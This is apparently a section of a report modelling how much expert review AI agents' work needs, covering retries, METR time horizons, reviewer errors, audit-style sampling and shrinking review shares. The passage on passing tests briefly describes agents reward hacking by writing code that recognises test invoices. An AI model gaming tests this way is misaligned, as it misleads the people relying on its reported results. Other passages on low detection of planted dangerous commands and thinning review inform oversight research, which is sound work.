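Real failures are not independent, because some tasks defeat the agent every time. Take one task from each of the three roughly equal groups that METR found near GPT-5's horizon, allow two attempts and suppose that attempts at the mixed task succeed half the time:

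| Kind of task | Expected reviews | Expected acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 1 | 1 |
| Always fails | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
| Total | 4.5 | 1.75 |

Dividing 4.5 by 1.75 gives 2.57 reviews per accepted task, instead of 2. If the same pattern holds for 40-hour tasks, an accepted module takes 25.7 review hours.

Second attempts take much more review time per accepted module than this average suggests. They add 1.5 reviews but only 0.25 acceptances, so each extra accepted module takes six reviews, or 60 hours, while an engineer could write it in 40. A third attempt would take ten reviews per extra module, and a fourth would take 18.

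These figures may be too pessimistic for a company that gives the agent the reviewer's comments. METR's six runs per task are independent, so the agent can't learn from its earlier failures. A reviewer who already knows the specification should also need less time for the second review. But comments won't help if the task is impossible.

Other models show the same pattern as GPT-5. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the task length at which there is a 50% chance that four runs all succeed. Averaged over the models METR tested, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be about seven times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the runs were independent, assuming the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

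### Having a person take over

GDPval, the OpenAI study that supplied most of the evidence for the review ratio, uses a different rule. The model tries once, an expert reviews the result, and if it isn't good enough the expert does the task. Leaving out the model's running time, the expected expert hours per finished task are

R + (1 − p) × T

For the billing module, this is 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30 hours, a quarter less than writing it without the agent. Only 10 of those hours are review, and a company should budget separately for the other 20, which are ordinary engineering work.

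Delegating saves time only if p exceeds R/T. With b = 1, this threshold is the review ratio, 25%. With b = 1.2, it rises with task length and passes 50% at 224 hours. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, tasks at the 50% horizon would therefore stop being worth delegating in about October 2027. With b = 0.5, the threshold for a 320-hour task is below 4%.

The company could also let the agent try more than once before a person takes over. For the 40-hour module, the expected expert hours are:

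| Attempts allowed | If failures are independent | If they follow GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 25 | 31.7 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 34.2 |

Another attempt takes R hours of review and, if it works, saves T hours of engineering, so it is worthwhile when its chance of success is above R/T. If failures are independent, that chance is always 50%. With GPT-5's pattern of failures, it falls to about 17% after the first failure, because most of the tasks that failed once will always fail. That is below the 25% threshold at b = 1 but above the 10% threshold for the same module at b = 0.5, so retries make most sense for work that is quick to check.

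The formula assumes that the expert starts again from nothing. If repairing a rejected module took 10 hours on average, the total would fall from 30 hours to 15. A company that logs repair separately from review can replace T in the formula with its own average repair time.

### Assigning tasks at the 50% or the 80% horizon

A company can have fewer failures by delegating shorter tasks. METR's logistic curve shows how many fewer. Writing H for the 50% horizon, the curve is

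p = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^g)

where g sets how steeply success falls with task length. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the worked case, g is 0.86. With H at 40 hours, a review ratio of 0.25 and a person who takes over after one failure, the cost varies with task length like this:

| Task length | Success rate | Expert hours per finished task | Share of task length |
|---|---|---|---|
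| 8 hours | 80% | 3.6 | 45% |
| 20 hours | 64% | 12.1 | 61% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 30 | 75% |
| 80 hours | 36% | 71.6 | 89% |
| 143 hours | 25% | 143 | 100% |

Five 8-hour tasks take 18 expert hours in total, compared with 30 for a single 40-hour task. Splitting the module into five therefore saves expert time only if dividing it and fitting the parts together takes less than 12 hours. It may take longer than that. Cotra guesses that dividing a six-month project would take two months, and the same one-third share of a 40-hour task is about 13 hours.

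The ratio between the two horizons is uncertain. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the pseudonymous forum user tdko in *tdko's shortform*. That ratio is 5.5, close to the factor of five. But METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, a ratio of almost 14. If that ratio applied to the worked case, the 80% horizon would be 2.9 hours instead of 8. Agents would succeed on 70% of 8-hour tasks, and the five parts of the module would take 22 expert hours instead of 18.

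The 14.5-hour estimate was soon lowered. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following noise in the data. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and in early March Cotra gave about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. According to METR's note, the results are becoming more sensitive to modelling choices like this one as agents solve more of its tasks.

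The 80% horizon can be even more sensitive. Zhao cites work by Moss, who allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The 80% horizon changed by about a factor of ten depending on whether Moss used the success rate on a typical task or the average over all tasks. For example, an agent might succeed 95% of the time on a typical 8-hour task, while a few unusually hard ones bring the average down to 80%. Someone budgeting for hundreds of tasks should use the average, because those tasks will include hard ones.

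METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so a projection can use the same doubling time for both. But its 80% figures could all be off by the same factor of two or three if the starting ratio between the two horizons is closer to 14 than to 5.

### Whether the risk of failure is constant within a task

If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, its success rate would decay like a radioactive substance. Ord proposed this in 2025, having found that it explained METR's original data well. Each agent would then have a half-life equal to its 50% horizon:

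p = 2^(−T/H)

With a 40-hour horizon, a constant risk gives a success rate of 25% at 80 hours and 6% at 160 hours, while the logistic curve with g = 0.86 gives 36% and 23%. The 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes with a constant risk but 12 minutes on the logistic curve. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

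Later analyses suggested that the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. According to Zhao, Hamilton fitted Weibull curves, whose shape parameter is 1 when the risk is constant and below 1 when it falls. Hamilton reported shapes of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then changed his mind and concluded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

Zhao argues that success curves cannot support this conclusion because they combine tasks of different difficulty. For example, half of all tasks might be hard, with a half-life of 10 hours, and the other half easy, with a half-life of 160 hours. The risk within each task never changes, but the combined curve would show a 27% chance of failure in the first 10 hours, then 20%, 14% and 10% in the next three blocks of 10 hours. The risk appears to fall because the hard tasks mostly fail early, which leaves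 mainly easy ones.

In Zhao's model, a logistic curve with g below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising risk, and one with g of exactly 1 is compatible with a constant or rising risk. The value of g is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. This is true of both GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, so we can't tell from their curves whether the risk is falling, constant or rising.

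Repeated runs of the same task give more information about how much tasks differ. If the agent succeeds on the same tasks each time, the differences between tasks must be large, and they can account for much of the apparent fall in risk. In Zhao's model, Merlet Echavarría's ratios of 2.3 to 2.4 correspond to a shape parameter of about 1.6, which means the risk rises during a task.

Even this assumes that the first hours of a long task are as hard as a short task of that length. Zhao tested this assumption on chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. An open model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A second model showed a larger drop between 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused the largest part of the effect. Small models doing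 arithmetic are very different from agents writing billing software, but the assumption failed in all four experiments, so it is hard to take for granted on METR's tasks.

The hours needed to review finished attempts depend on how often attempts succeed and whether failures repeat, so the dispute doesn't affect them. It matters to a company that plans to review long tasks in stages. Suppose all 40-hour tasks are equally hard and half of them fail. A perfect check after the first quarter of the work would catch 52% of the eventual failures if the shape is 0.6, 32% if the risk is constant and only 15% if the shape is 1.6. In the last case, passing the early check would raise a task's chance of success only slightly.

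### Passing the tests and deserving acceptance

A code change can pass automatic tests and still not deserve acceptance. METR's study of open-source maintainers used SWE-bench, a benchmark of fixes to real software projects, scored with each project's own tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed, citing poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions.

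If the same share applied to the billing module, the agent would pass the tests half the time and deserve acceptance a quarter of the time. The four reviews per acceptable module would then take as long as writing the module, even if failures were independent. The share could easily differ for a module, because the SWE-bench fixes are only a few lines long and the agents in the study are older than today's. A reviewer might also accept a module with clumsy code if it calculated every invoice correctly.

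The tests are still useful for deciding which modules an expert needs to review. If the company reviews only modules that pass, half of the attempts never reach the expert, and the number of reviews per acceptable module falls from four to two. This assumes that every acceptable module passes. If one fails, perhaps because a test checks for exact wording that the specification didn't require, an expert may never learn that the agent succeeded.

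An agent can also pass by cheating, for example by writing code that recognises the test invoices and returns the expected totals. METR calls this a reward hack and corrects the scores before it calculates a horizon, so its published figures exclude the cheating it caught. A company that counts every passing test will measure a higher success rate for the same agent.

AI can do some of this screening where no test exists, but probably less well. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. If models judge arguments less well than people do, using them to filter research reports or strategy papers will remove some good work and let some bad work through.

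### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

Reviewers make mistakes in both directions, and the costs are different. A wrongly rejected module leads to another attempt or to an engineer rewriting something that already worked. A wrongly accepted one goes into use, where the error may cost far more than the review. Let e be the share of good work that the reviewer rejects and m the share of bad work that the reviewer accepts. The share of attempts accepted is then

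p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × m

Only the first part is work the company can use. Suppose p is 0.5, a person spends 40 hours redoing each rejected module, and each wrongly accepted module costs 100 hours. Three reviewers who each spend 10 hours per module could have very different results:

| Reviewer | Good work rejected (e) | Bad work accepted (m) | Review | Redoing rejected work | Loss from bad work | Total hours |
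|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 10% | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Lenient | 10% | 40% | 10 | 14 | 20 | 44 |
| Strict | 32% | 5% | 10 | 25.4 | 2.5 | 37.9 |

The lenient reviewer looks the most productive in the company's records because they accept 65% of the modules, so the company appears to pay for 1.5 reviews per accepted module instead of the careful reviewer's 2. But 31% of the modules the lenient reviewer accepts are bad, compared with 10% for the careful reviewer. A company that uses its acceptance rate as p will therefore underestimate the cost of usable work whenever its reviewers miss a lot of errors.

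The strict reviewer's 32% is the share of already merged, human-written fixes that the maintainers in METR's study rejected. Some of those rejections may have been correct, since a project's standards can change. If all were mistakes, they would add an average of 6.4 hours per module here, because an engineer would needlessly replace 16% of all modules, at 40 hours each. Those hours are engineering time, so a count of review hours leaves them out.

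Retries make wrong acceptances more likely, because each bad attempt gives the reviewer another chance to miss an error. If a careful reviewer accepts 10% of bad work, a task the agent can never do has a 19% chance of ending in a wrong acceptance within two attempts and a 41% chance within five. With GPT-5's pattern of failures, 10% of accepted work is bad if the agent gets one attempt per task, and 37% is bad if it keeps trying until the reviewer accepts something.

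## Choosing what share of tasks to review

All the projections so far assume that an expert reviews every finished task. If the expert reviews only a share s of them, the average falls to s × R hours per task produced. In the worked case with a 4-month doubling time, each review in December 2027 still takes 80 hours, but reviewing one task in eight lowers the average to 10 hours per task produced, the same as full review today.

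To keep the average constant, the share has to fall as fast as review hours rise:

s(t) = s0 × 2^(−b × t/D)

The share halves every D/b months. Starting from full review, with b = 1, it falls like this:

| Doubling time | | Dec 2026 | Dec 2027 | Dec 2028 | Dec 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Hours per review | 10 | 33 | 108 | 353 |
| | Share reviewed | All | 1 in 3.3 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 35 |
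| 4 months | Hours per review | 10 | 80 | 640 | 5,120 |
| | Share reviewed | All | 1 in 8 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 512 |

With a 4-month doubling time, the share in December 2029 would be one in 23 at b = 0.5 and about one in 1,780 at b = 1.2.

If the average review hours per task stay constant, total review hours stay constant only if the number of tasks does too. The company whose agents finish 30 tasks a week has ten experts who review for a total of 300 hours a week. By December 2027, 30 tasks at the horizon contain eight times as much work, and the experts can review about four of them a week. At b = 1, this extra work is the only reason the company would need to review a sample instead of every task.

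Sampling also leaves most of the bad work in use. At the 50% horizon, about 13 of the 26 unreviewed tasks each week would be bad. Reviewing a small share makes sense only if agents rarely fail at the tasks, or after reliable tests have removed most of the failures.

### How much agent work people inspect now

The best evidence comes from public software projects, where people have started to review more of what agents write. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) traced pull requests in 2,860 GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written changes had no human review. By February 2026 that share had dropped to about 12%, close to the 14% for human-written changes.

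The share also depends on whether the person who started the agent counts as a reviewer. Averaged across projects over the whole period, that person was the only one who examined the change in 40% of cases, and someone else took part in another 25%. So s is about 0.25 for a company that wants an independent review, but about 0.66 if the person who started the agent counts.

Other counts vary just as widely. In Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, 44% of 230 agent-written changes merged in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer. The reviewed share ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, people visibly took part in reviewing only 16% of agent-written changes. But in projects with both agent-written and human-written changes, they took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the people's, so the low overall figure may reflect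 the projects more than the agents. Some of this participation also wasn't evaluation, since 28% of the human comments on agents' changes in the full dataset were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found human involvement in 15% of 364 merged changes. Involvement meant visible feedback or a reviewer's own edits, so a change that an expert read closely and approved without comment would not count.

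Company policies often require more review than developers actually do. According to LeadDev, a trade publication, 57% of organisations require manual review of all AI-generated code. In Sonar's *State of Code*, a survey of over 1,100 developers by a company that sells code-checking tools, only 48% said they always verify AI code before committing it. The two surveys had different respondents, but a company could easily be wrong to assume that s, the share of tasks reviewed, is 1 because its policy requires it.

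People also supervise agents less as they gain experience with them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code automatically approve all its actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. In such sessions, the final review may be the first time anyone looks closely at the work.

These figures all concern programming, and most of the changes were probably much smaller than a 40-hour module, so the figures are weak evidence about how often people review a week's work.

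### What a clean random sample can show

If a share d of all tasks is defective, the chance that n randomly chosen tasks are all good is (1 − d)^n. When d is 1%, this chance first falls below 5% at n = 299. So if experts review 299 randomly chosen tasks and find no defects, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its tasks are defective. This assumes that reviewers catch every defect and that the company has many more tasks than it reviews.

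At 10 hours each, 299 reviews take 2,990 hours. At 80 hours each they take 23,920 hours, and at 5,120 hours each they take 1.5 million. A looser limit requires far fewer reviews. In PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, 60 items with no deviations are enough to support a limit of 5%. Reviewing 60 tasks would take 600 hours at today's 10 hours each.

The required sample hardly grows with the total number of tasks once that number is large. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), an international standard for inspecting shipments of plants and fruit, gives sample sizes for the same 1% limit: 258 items from a shipment of 1,000, 294 from 10,000 and 298 from 200,000 or more.

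A fixed share is therefore a poor standard. Suppose 1% of tasks are defective and a company reviews 10% of them. Its sample has a 10% chance of including a defective task if there are 100 tasks and a 65% chance if there are 1,000, and it is almost certain to include one if there are 10,000.

To pass such a test reliably, agents need a defect rate well below the limit. If the true rate is 0.5%, all 299 tasks will be free of defects only 22% of the time. A plan that allows one defect needs 473 reviews. The company has to choose its plan beforehand, because IPPC doesn't allow inspectors to repeat a valid sample to try for a different result. With a 1% defect rate, a single sample has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of five passes is 23%.

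The tasks should also form a fairly uniform group. Plant inspectors separate shipments by origin, grower and variety, and the equivalent for agents would be one model doing one kind of work. At 30 tasks a week, a company that reviews every task will have reviewed 299 in ten weeks, while one that reviews one in eight will need 80 weeks. By then the horizon would have doubled more than four times, and the company would probably have changed models.

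With a constant 15,600 review hours a year, or 300 a week, a clean sample supports a weaker limit every year. The table applies the review times projected for each December to a full year of reviewing:

| | Reviews per year, D = 7 | Defect rate below | Reviews per year, D = 4 | Defect rate below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2027 | 475 | 0.6% | 195 | 1.5% |
| Dec 2028 | 144 | 2.1% | 24 | 12% |
| Dec 2029 | 44 | 6.6% | 3 | 63% |

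In the 4-month case, reviewing a falling share of tasks keeps the review budget constant, but by the end of 2029 it leaves the company knowing almost nothing about the quality of its agents' work.

### When reviewers miss defects or report false ones

If reviewers accept a share m of bad work, a random review finds a defect with probability d × (1 − m). The number of clean reviews needed for 95% confidence is then

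n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − d × (1 − m))

For a limit of 1%, this gives:

| Share of defects caught | Reviews | Hours at 10 per review | Hours at 80 per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 2,990 | 23,920 |
| 90% | 332 | 3,320 | 26,560 |
| 50% | 598 | 5,980 | 47,840 |
| 13.6% | 2,202 | 22,020 | 176,160 |

The lowest detection rate comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one of the agent's permission requests in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A request takes seconds to approve, so a 10-hour review should have a far higher detection rate.

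The same article has some evidence that people examine larger decisions more closely. Users reject 3% of single permission requests and 39% of the plans the agent proposes, though plans may deserve rejection more often. If frequent approvals make people careless, reviewing fewer tasks thoroughly could catch more mistakes than glancing at all of them.

The formula works only for defects that reviewers sometimes catch. The PCAOB warns that an auditor who examines every item can still miss an error by using the wrong procedure or failing to recognise the error. If no reviewer knows about the large customer's special contract, even 2,202 clean reviews can't establish an upper bound on how often agents get that customer's invoices wrong.

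If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of good work, they have only a 5% chance of reviewing 299 flawless tasks without reporting a defect. A second expert should therefore confirm each reported defect before the company counts it.

### Common defects and rare disasters

Random samples are good for measuring common problems. If reviewers find a real defect in 20 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, the rate of detectable defects is probably between 13% and 29%. This range is precise enough to decide that the agent needs better instructions or shorter tasks.

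Small samples are much worse at catching a single serious failure. Suppose one of this year's modules would charge every customer twice. The chance that review catches it is s × (1 − m), where s is the share of tasks reviewed and m is the share of such errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 90% of such errors, the chance is 90% with full review, 11% with one task in eight and less than 0.2% with one in 512. Reviewing more tasks helps only if the share rises too. A company that reviews 1,000 tasks out of 8,000 has the same 11% chance as one that reviews 10 out of 80.

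If this kind of failure keeps recurring, a company that reviews one task in eight will first catch it, on average, around the eighth occurrence. That delay may be acceptable for a misaligned table in a report, but not for double billing.

The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling. Applied to agent work, this rule sets a minimum for s, the share of tasks reviewed. If 5% of tasks involve payments and an expert reviews all of them, s can't fall below 5%. With a 4-month doubling time, s reaches that minimum around May 2028. Average review hours per task produced then start rising again, from 10 to 256 by December 2029.

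### Choosing tasks by risk

In a simple random sample, every task has the same chance of selection, so the sample's defect rate is an unbiased estimate of the true one, apart from reviewers' mistakes. Bias usually comes from people picking whichever tasks are convenient, who probably choose too many short ones. Having a computer draw the tasks at random prevents this.

Risk-weighted sampling reviews more of the tasks that are likely to be bad. Suppose that a company can review 125 of 1,000 tasks. Of these tasks, 100 are high-risk, with a 10% defect rate, and 900 are low-risk, with a 1% defect rate. If reviewers miss nothing, the average results are:

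| | Random | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk tasks reviewed | 12.5 | 100 |
| Low-risk tasks reviewed | 112.5 | 25 |
| Defects found | 2.4 | 10.3 |
| Defect rate in the sample | 1.9% | 8.2% |

Reviewers find four times as many defects in the risk-weighted sample, but its raw defect rate is more than four times the true 1.9%. To correct this, the company estimates the number of defects in each group separately and adds the results, as the PCAOB requires. Each low-risk review represents 36 tasks, so a defect found in one counts as 36.

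The corrected estimate is right on average but very noisy. The 25 low-risk reviews find no defects 78% of the time, which gives an overall estimate of 1%. If they find one defect, the estimate rises to 4.6%. If the company reviewed no low-risk tasks, it could not estimate their defect rate by reweighting its other reviews.

Weighting by risk can also shrink the sample needed to support a limit, but the company has to know how much riskier the risky group is. EFSA's *Update of general guidelines for statistically sound and risk-based surveys* (2025), a guide to plant-pest surveys, requires the relative risk and the share of the population it applies to. Ausvet's online calculator for animal diseases compares a risk-based sample with a representative one.

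For example, suppose a tenth of tasks are ten times as likely to be defective as the rest. If 1% of all tasks were defective, the rate in the risky tenth would be 5.3%, and 56 clean reviews there would be enough for 95% confidence, instead of 299. But if those tasks are only twice as likely to be defective, the same 56 reviews give 64% confidence.

Software projects already seem to choose which changes to review based on risk. Among projects that merge some changes unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 41% of refactors (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the unreviewed share ranged only from 8% to 14%. Skipping review of tests may be a mistake, though, because a faulty test can let bad code through for years.

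Risk depends on how many hours a failure would lose as well as how likely it is. Reviewing a task is worthwhile if the chance of a defect, times the share of defects reviewers catch, times the hours lost if the defect gets through, exceeds the review time, R. With 10-hour reviews, a 90% detection rate and a loss of 100 hours, the chance of a defect has to be above 11%. With 80-hour reviews, it has to be above 89% if the loss is still 100 hours, but only above 11% if the loss also grows eightfold, to 800 hours.

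### Reading part of every task

The expert could also read an eighth of each task instead of reading every eighth task in full. This lowers the review ratio r in the formula and leaves s at 1.

Reviewing only part of each task saves less time than it seems to. Of the 10 hours for the billing module, the expert spends three on the specification, the existing invoices and the written verdict, however little of the code they read. Reading and running an eighth of the module takes another 0.9 hours, for a total of 3.9 hours per task. Reviewing one whole module in eight averages 1.25 hours per task.

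Reading parts also makes some errors much harder to find than others. Take the 320-hour system with 40 parts, and suppose the expert reads five of them, chosen at random:

- An error confined to one part has a 12.5% chance of being in the sample.
- A conflict between two particular parts has a 1.3% chance, because the expert has to read both.
- A misunderstood tax rule that affects ten parts has a 78% chance of appearing at least once.

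A company that ignored these differences would conclude that its agents rarely produce conflicts between parts. It can correct the estimate by counting each conflict found in this way 78 times, but the sample would contain so few that the result would be almost useless. It would be better to sample connected parts together and test the whole system separately.

Parts of the same task also tend to be good or bad together. IPPC notes that a sample gives less confidence when pests cluster. If an expert reads five parts from each of 60 tasks and finds no defects, the 300 clean parts would support an upper limit of 1% on the defect rate if they were independent. If the parts of a task are always all good or all bad, they count as only 60 reviews, and the limit is 5%. Reading one part from each of 300 tasks would avoid this, but the expert would have to learn 300 specifications.

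### What a defect in the sample costs

The planned share is only a minimum, because a company that finds a defect may have to check the tasks it skipped. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on acceptance sampling, describes inspecting every item from a period in which the sample had too many defects.

Suppose the company with 30 tasks a week reviews one in eight, each review takes 80 hours, and if reviewers find a single defect, they review the rest of that week's tasks. Those extra reviews take another 2,100 hours. If 1% of tasks are defective and reviewers catch 90% of defects, the extra reviews are needed in about 3% of weeks and add an average of 70 hours a week to the planned 300. If 10% are defective, they are needed in about 30% of weeks and add an average of roughly 630 hours a week. The company then reviews an average of 39% of its tasks instead of the planned 12.5%, and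 needs about 31 experts instead of ten.

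## Checking the projection against time now spent on review

The review formula also predicts how much time people spend on review today. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, or 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour day (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*).

Converting running time into task length requires an assumption about how fast agents work compared with people. If agents work three times as fast, 24.8 agent-hours contain work that would take a person 74.4 hours. At a review ratio of 0.25, reviewing that work would take 18.6 hours, or 2.3 eight-hour days for every day a person works. Even if agents were no faster than people, review would take 6.2 hours of each eight-hour day.

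The gap has probably grown since August. The Rundown AI reports that running time averaged 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day in October, which would mean 4.3 days of review on the same assumptions. The August and October figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but running time did grow fast over the summer. Before June, OpenAI's total agent running time was still less than its human labour.

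### Where the missing review hours go

Researchers can't do 2.3 days of review per day, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong for this kind of work. If they actually spend a quarter of their time on review and only the ratio is wrong, the ratio would have to be 0.027 instead of 0.25. Smaller changes to several inputs would have the same effect. For example, half of the running time might produce finished work, experts might review a third of that work, and the ratio might be 0.16.

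Much of the time agents spend running probably produces little to read. An agent that watches a training run overnight may leave a one-line message, and five agents that look for the same bug may produce one fix. Other runs fail so obviously that a researcher can discard the result in seconds. Researchers can also check some of the work with a direct test, such as timing a script that is supposed to run faster.

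The average also hides large differences between researchers. In August, the median researcher at OpenAI used over $600 of computing a day at list prices, while one at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. If running time is similarly uneven, the typical researcher has much less to review than the average, and the heaviest users have far more than anyone could read.

People leave a lot of agents' output unread. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much output in June 2026 as in November 2025, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Someone who could read all of their output in ten minutes a day in November would have needed over eight hours a day in June. Many of those tokens are probably commands and working notes that no reviewer needs, so the increase doesn't show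 that people skipped the finished work.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise, which suggests that the review ratio is higher for specialised work. But a scientist who reads an answer carefully and agrees with it sends no message, so the share of answers checked could be well above a third.

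Some review also happens before the agent finishes. Over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks at OpenAI involved at least one intervention, and a researcher usually has to read some of the work before intervening. Suppose an engineer checks the unfinished billing module five times, for half an hour each time, and what they learn shortens the final review from 10 hours to 8. The review ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but the engineer's total time rises from 10 hours to 10.5. A company whose ratio falls should therefore check whether steering time has gone up.

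Working time would be a better basis for this check than running time. OpenAI's November report covers how its researchers spend their time, and other companies could collect similar data from activity logs, as long as they record steering and review separately.

### What timed studies of people working with AI measure

Experiments that time people working with AI usually measure total working time, which is only an upper limit on review time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours. That time includes all active work, so review took at most that long. A program can time the script,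 so this task should be unusually quick to check.

Timing a task is harder when people run several agents at once. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hours per task in its second study were unreliable for developers who did this. If someone supervises four agents for two hours, the log could show two hours for each task, or eight in total, for two hours of work. Johnston and colleagues report that over 10% of Codex users manage at least three agents at once at some point in a week.

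The records that agents keep could help measure how much time people now spend on review. METR's *Notes* include Deng's analysis of 5,305 transcripts of METR staff using Claude Code, as another way to estimate productivity gains. But a transcript alone can't show whether someone who took 40 minutes to reply was reading the code or doing something else.

### Anthropic's code output

Anthropic's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per person per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports this figure from the company's October filing to go public. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), also about the filing, reports that Claude writes 90% of its own code.

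People probably can't still read each line as they did in 2024. Suppose an engineer that year contributed 50 lines a day and a colleague read 200 lines an hour, so the review took 15 minutes. At 45 times the output, reading the 2,250 lines produced each day would take more than 11 hours.

If review time per engineer hasn't changed since 2024, review time per line has fallen by 98%. If review time per engineer has risen sixfold, say from one hour a day to six, review time per line has still fallen by 87%. Measured from mid-2024, review time per line halved every 4.6 months in the first case and every 8.8 months in the second.

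However, lines of code are a poor measure of task length. If agents use twice as many lines as people for the same job, review time per hour of work has fallen by only half as large a factor as review time per line. The amount of code can also grow faster than the amount of useful work. Writing for METR in July, Kwa argued that an earlier Anthropic figure, that contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as before AI, plausibly meant coding agents had more than doubled researchers' productivity. The output figures also don't measure how many errors reviewers miss, so the drop in review time per line could come from better tools, automatic tests or careless reading.

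### If the review ratio keeps falling

The projections so far have kept the review ratio constant. Suppose instead that AI help halves it every H months. (H now stands for this halving time, not for the 50% horizon as in the success curve.) Review hours are then

R(t) = R0 × 2^(t × (b/D − 1/H))

The exponent b/D is the number of times per month that longer tasks double the review hours, and 1/H is the number of times per month that AI help halves them. Review hours stay flat only if these rates are equal, that is, if H = D/b. With b = 1, the ratio has to halve as often as the horizon doubles.

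The table starts from a ratio of 0.25 and a 10-hour review in December 2026, with b = 1:

| Ratio halves every | Ratio in Dec 2029 | Review per hour of work | Hours per review, D = 4 | Hours per review, D = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.25 | 15 minutes | 5,120 | 353 |
| 24 months | 0.088 | 5.3 minutes | 1,810 | 125 |
| 12 months | 0.031 | 1.9 minutes | 640 | 44 |
| 7 months | 0.007 | 25 seconds | 145 | 10 |
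| 4 months | 0.0005 | 1.8 seconds | 10 | 0.7 |

So in the 4-month case, if reviews stay at 10 hours, reviewers will spend less than two seconds on each hour of work by the end of 2029.

In the earlier example of Lijo's search formula, a 10-hour review of the 40-hour billing module catches 92% of serious errors. A 10-hour review of a 20,480-hour task would catch the same share only if AI help made errors in that task as quick to find as errors in the billing module are today. If search time instead grew in proportion to the size of the task, the review would catch about 0.5% of serious errors.

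A ratio can also stop falling because AI speeds up only part of the review. If AI took over reading and running the billing module's code, the expert would still have 3 hours of other review work, and the ratio would have halved less than twice. OpenAI expects the same pattern in research generally, with the tasks hardest to automate taking a growing share of people's effort.

A company can estimate H by measuring its ratio twice, a year apart, on tasks of similar length. Both measurements should use the review time needed to catch the same share of planted errors. If the ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.20, H is about 37 months. With D = 4, review hours would then double every 4.5 months instead of every 4, so a 20% drop in the ratio every year would hardly change the projection.

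### Whether AI help saves time without missing more errors

The best result so far comes from the students who used the FactReview tool, who found more issues in about a quarter of the time. That almost halves review time twice, which would offset about 8 months of growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months. The students who used OpenAI's Codex agent saved enough time to offset 6 months of growth. To keep review hours flat until the end of 2029, reviewers would need nine such halvings in all, even as the work keeps getting longer.

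The savings may shrink on larger work, just as the advantage in merging time shrank with Copilot's reviews. Experts also need time to assess AI criticism. If an AI reviewer makes ten times as many criticisms of a system ten times as large, and an expert has to assess them all, the time spent assessing them grows in proportion to the size of the system.

Automatic tests can shorten a review, but writing tests that the expert can trust takes time too. If an engineer spends 6 hours writing tests that shorten the module's review from 10 hours to 5, the company has lost an hour, unless it can reuse the tests on the next attempt.

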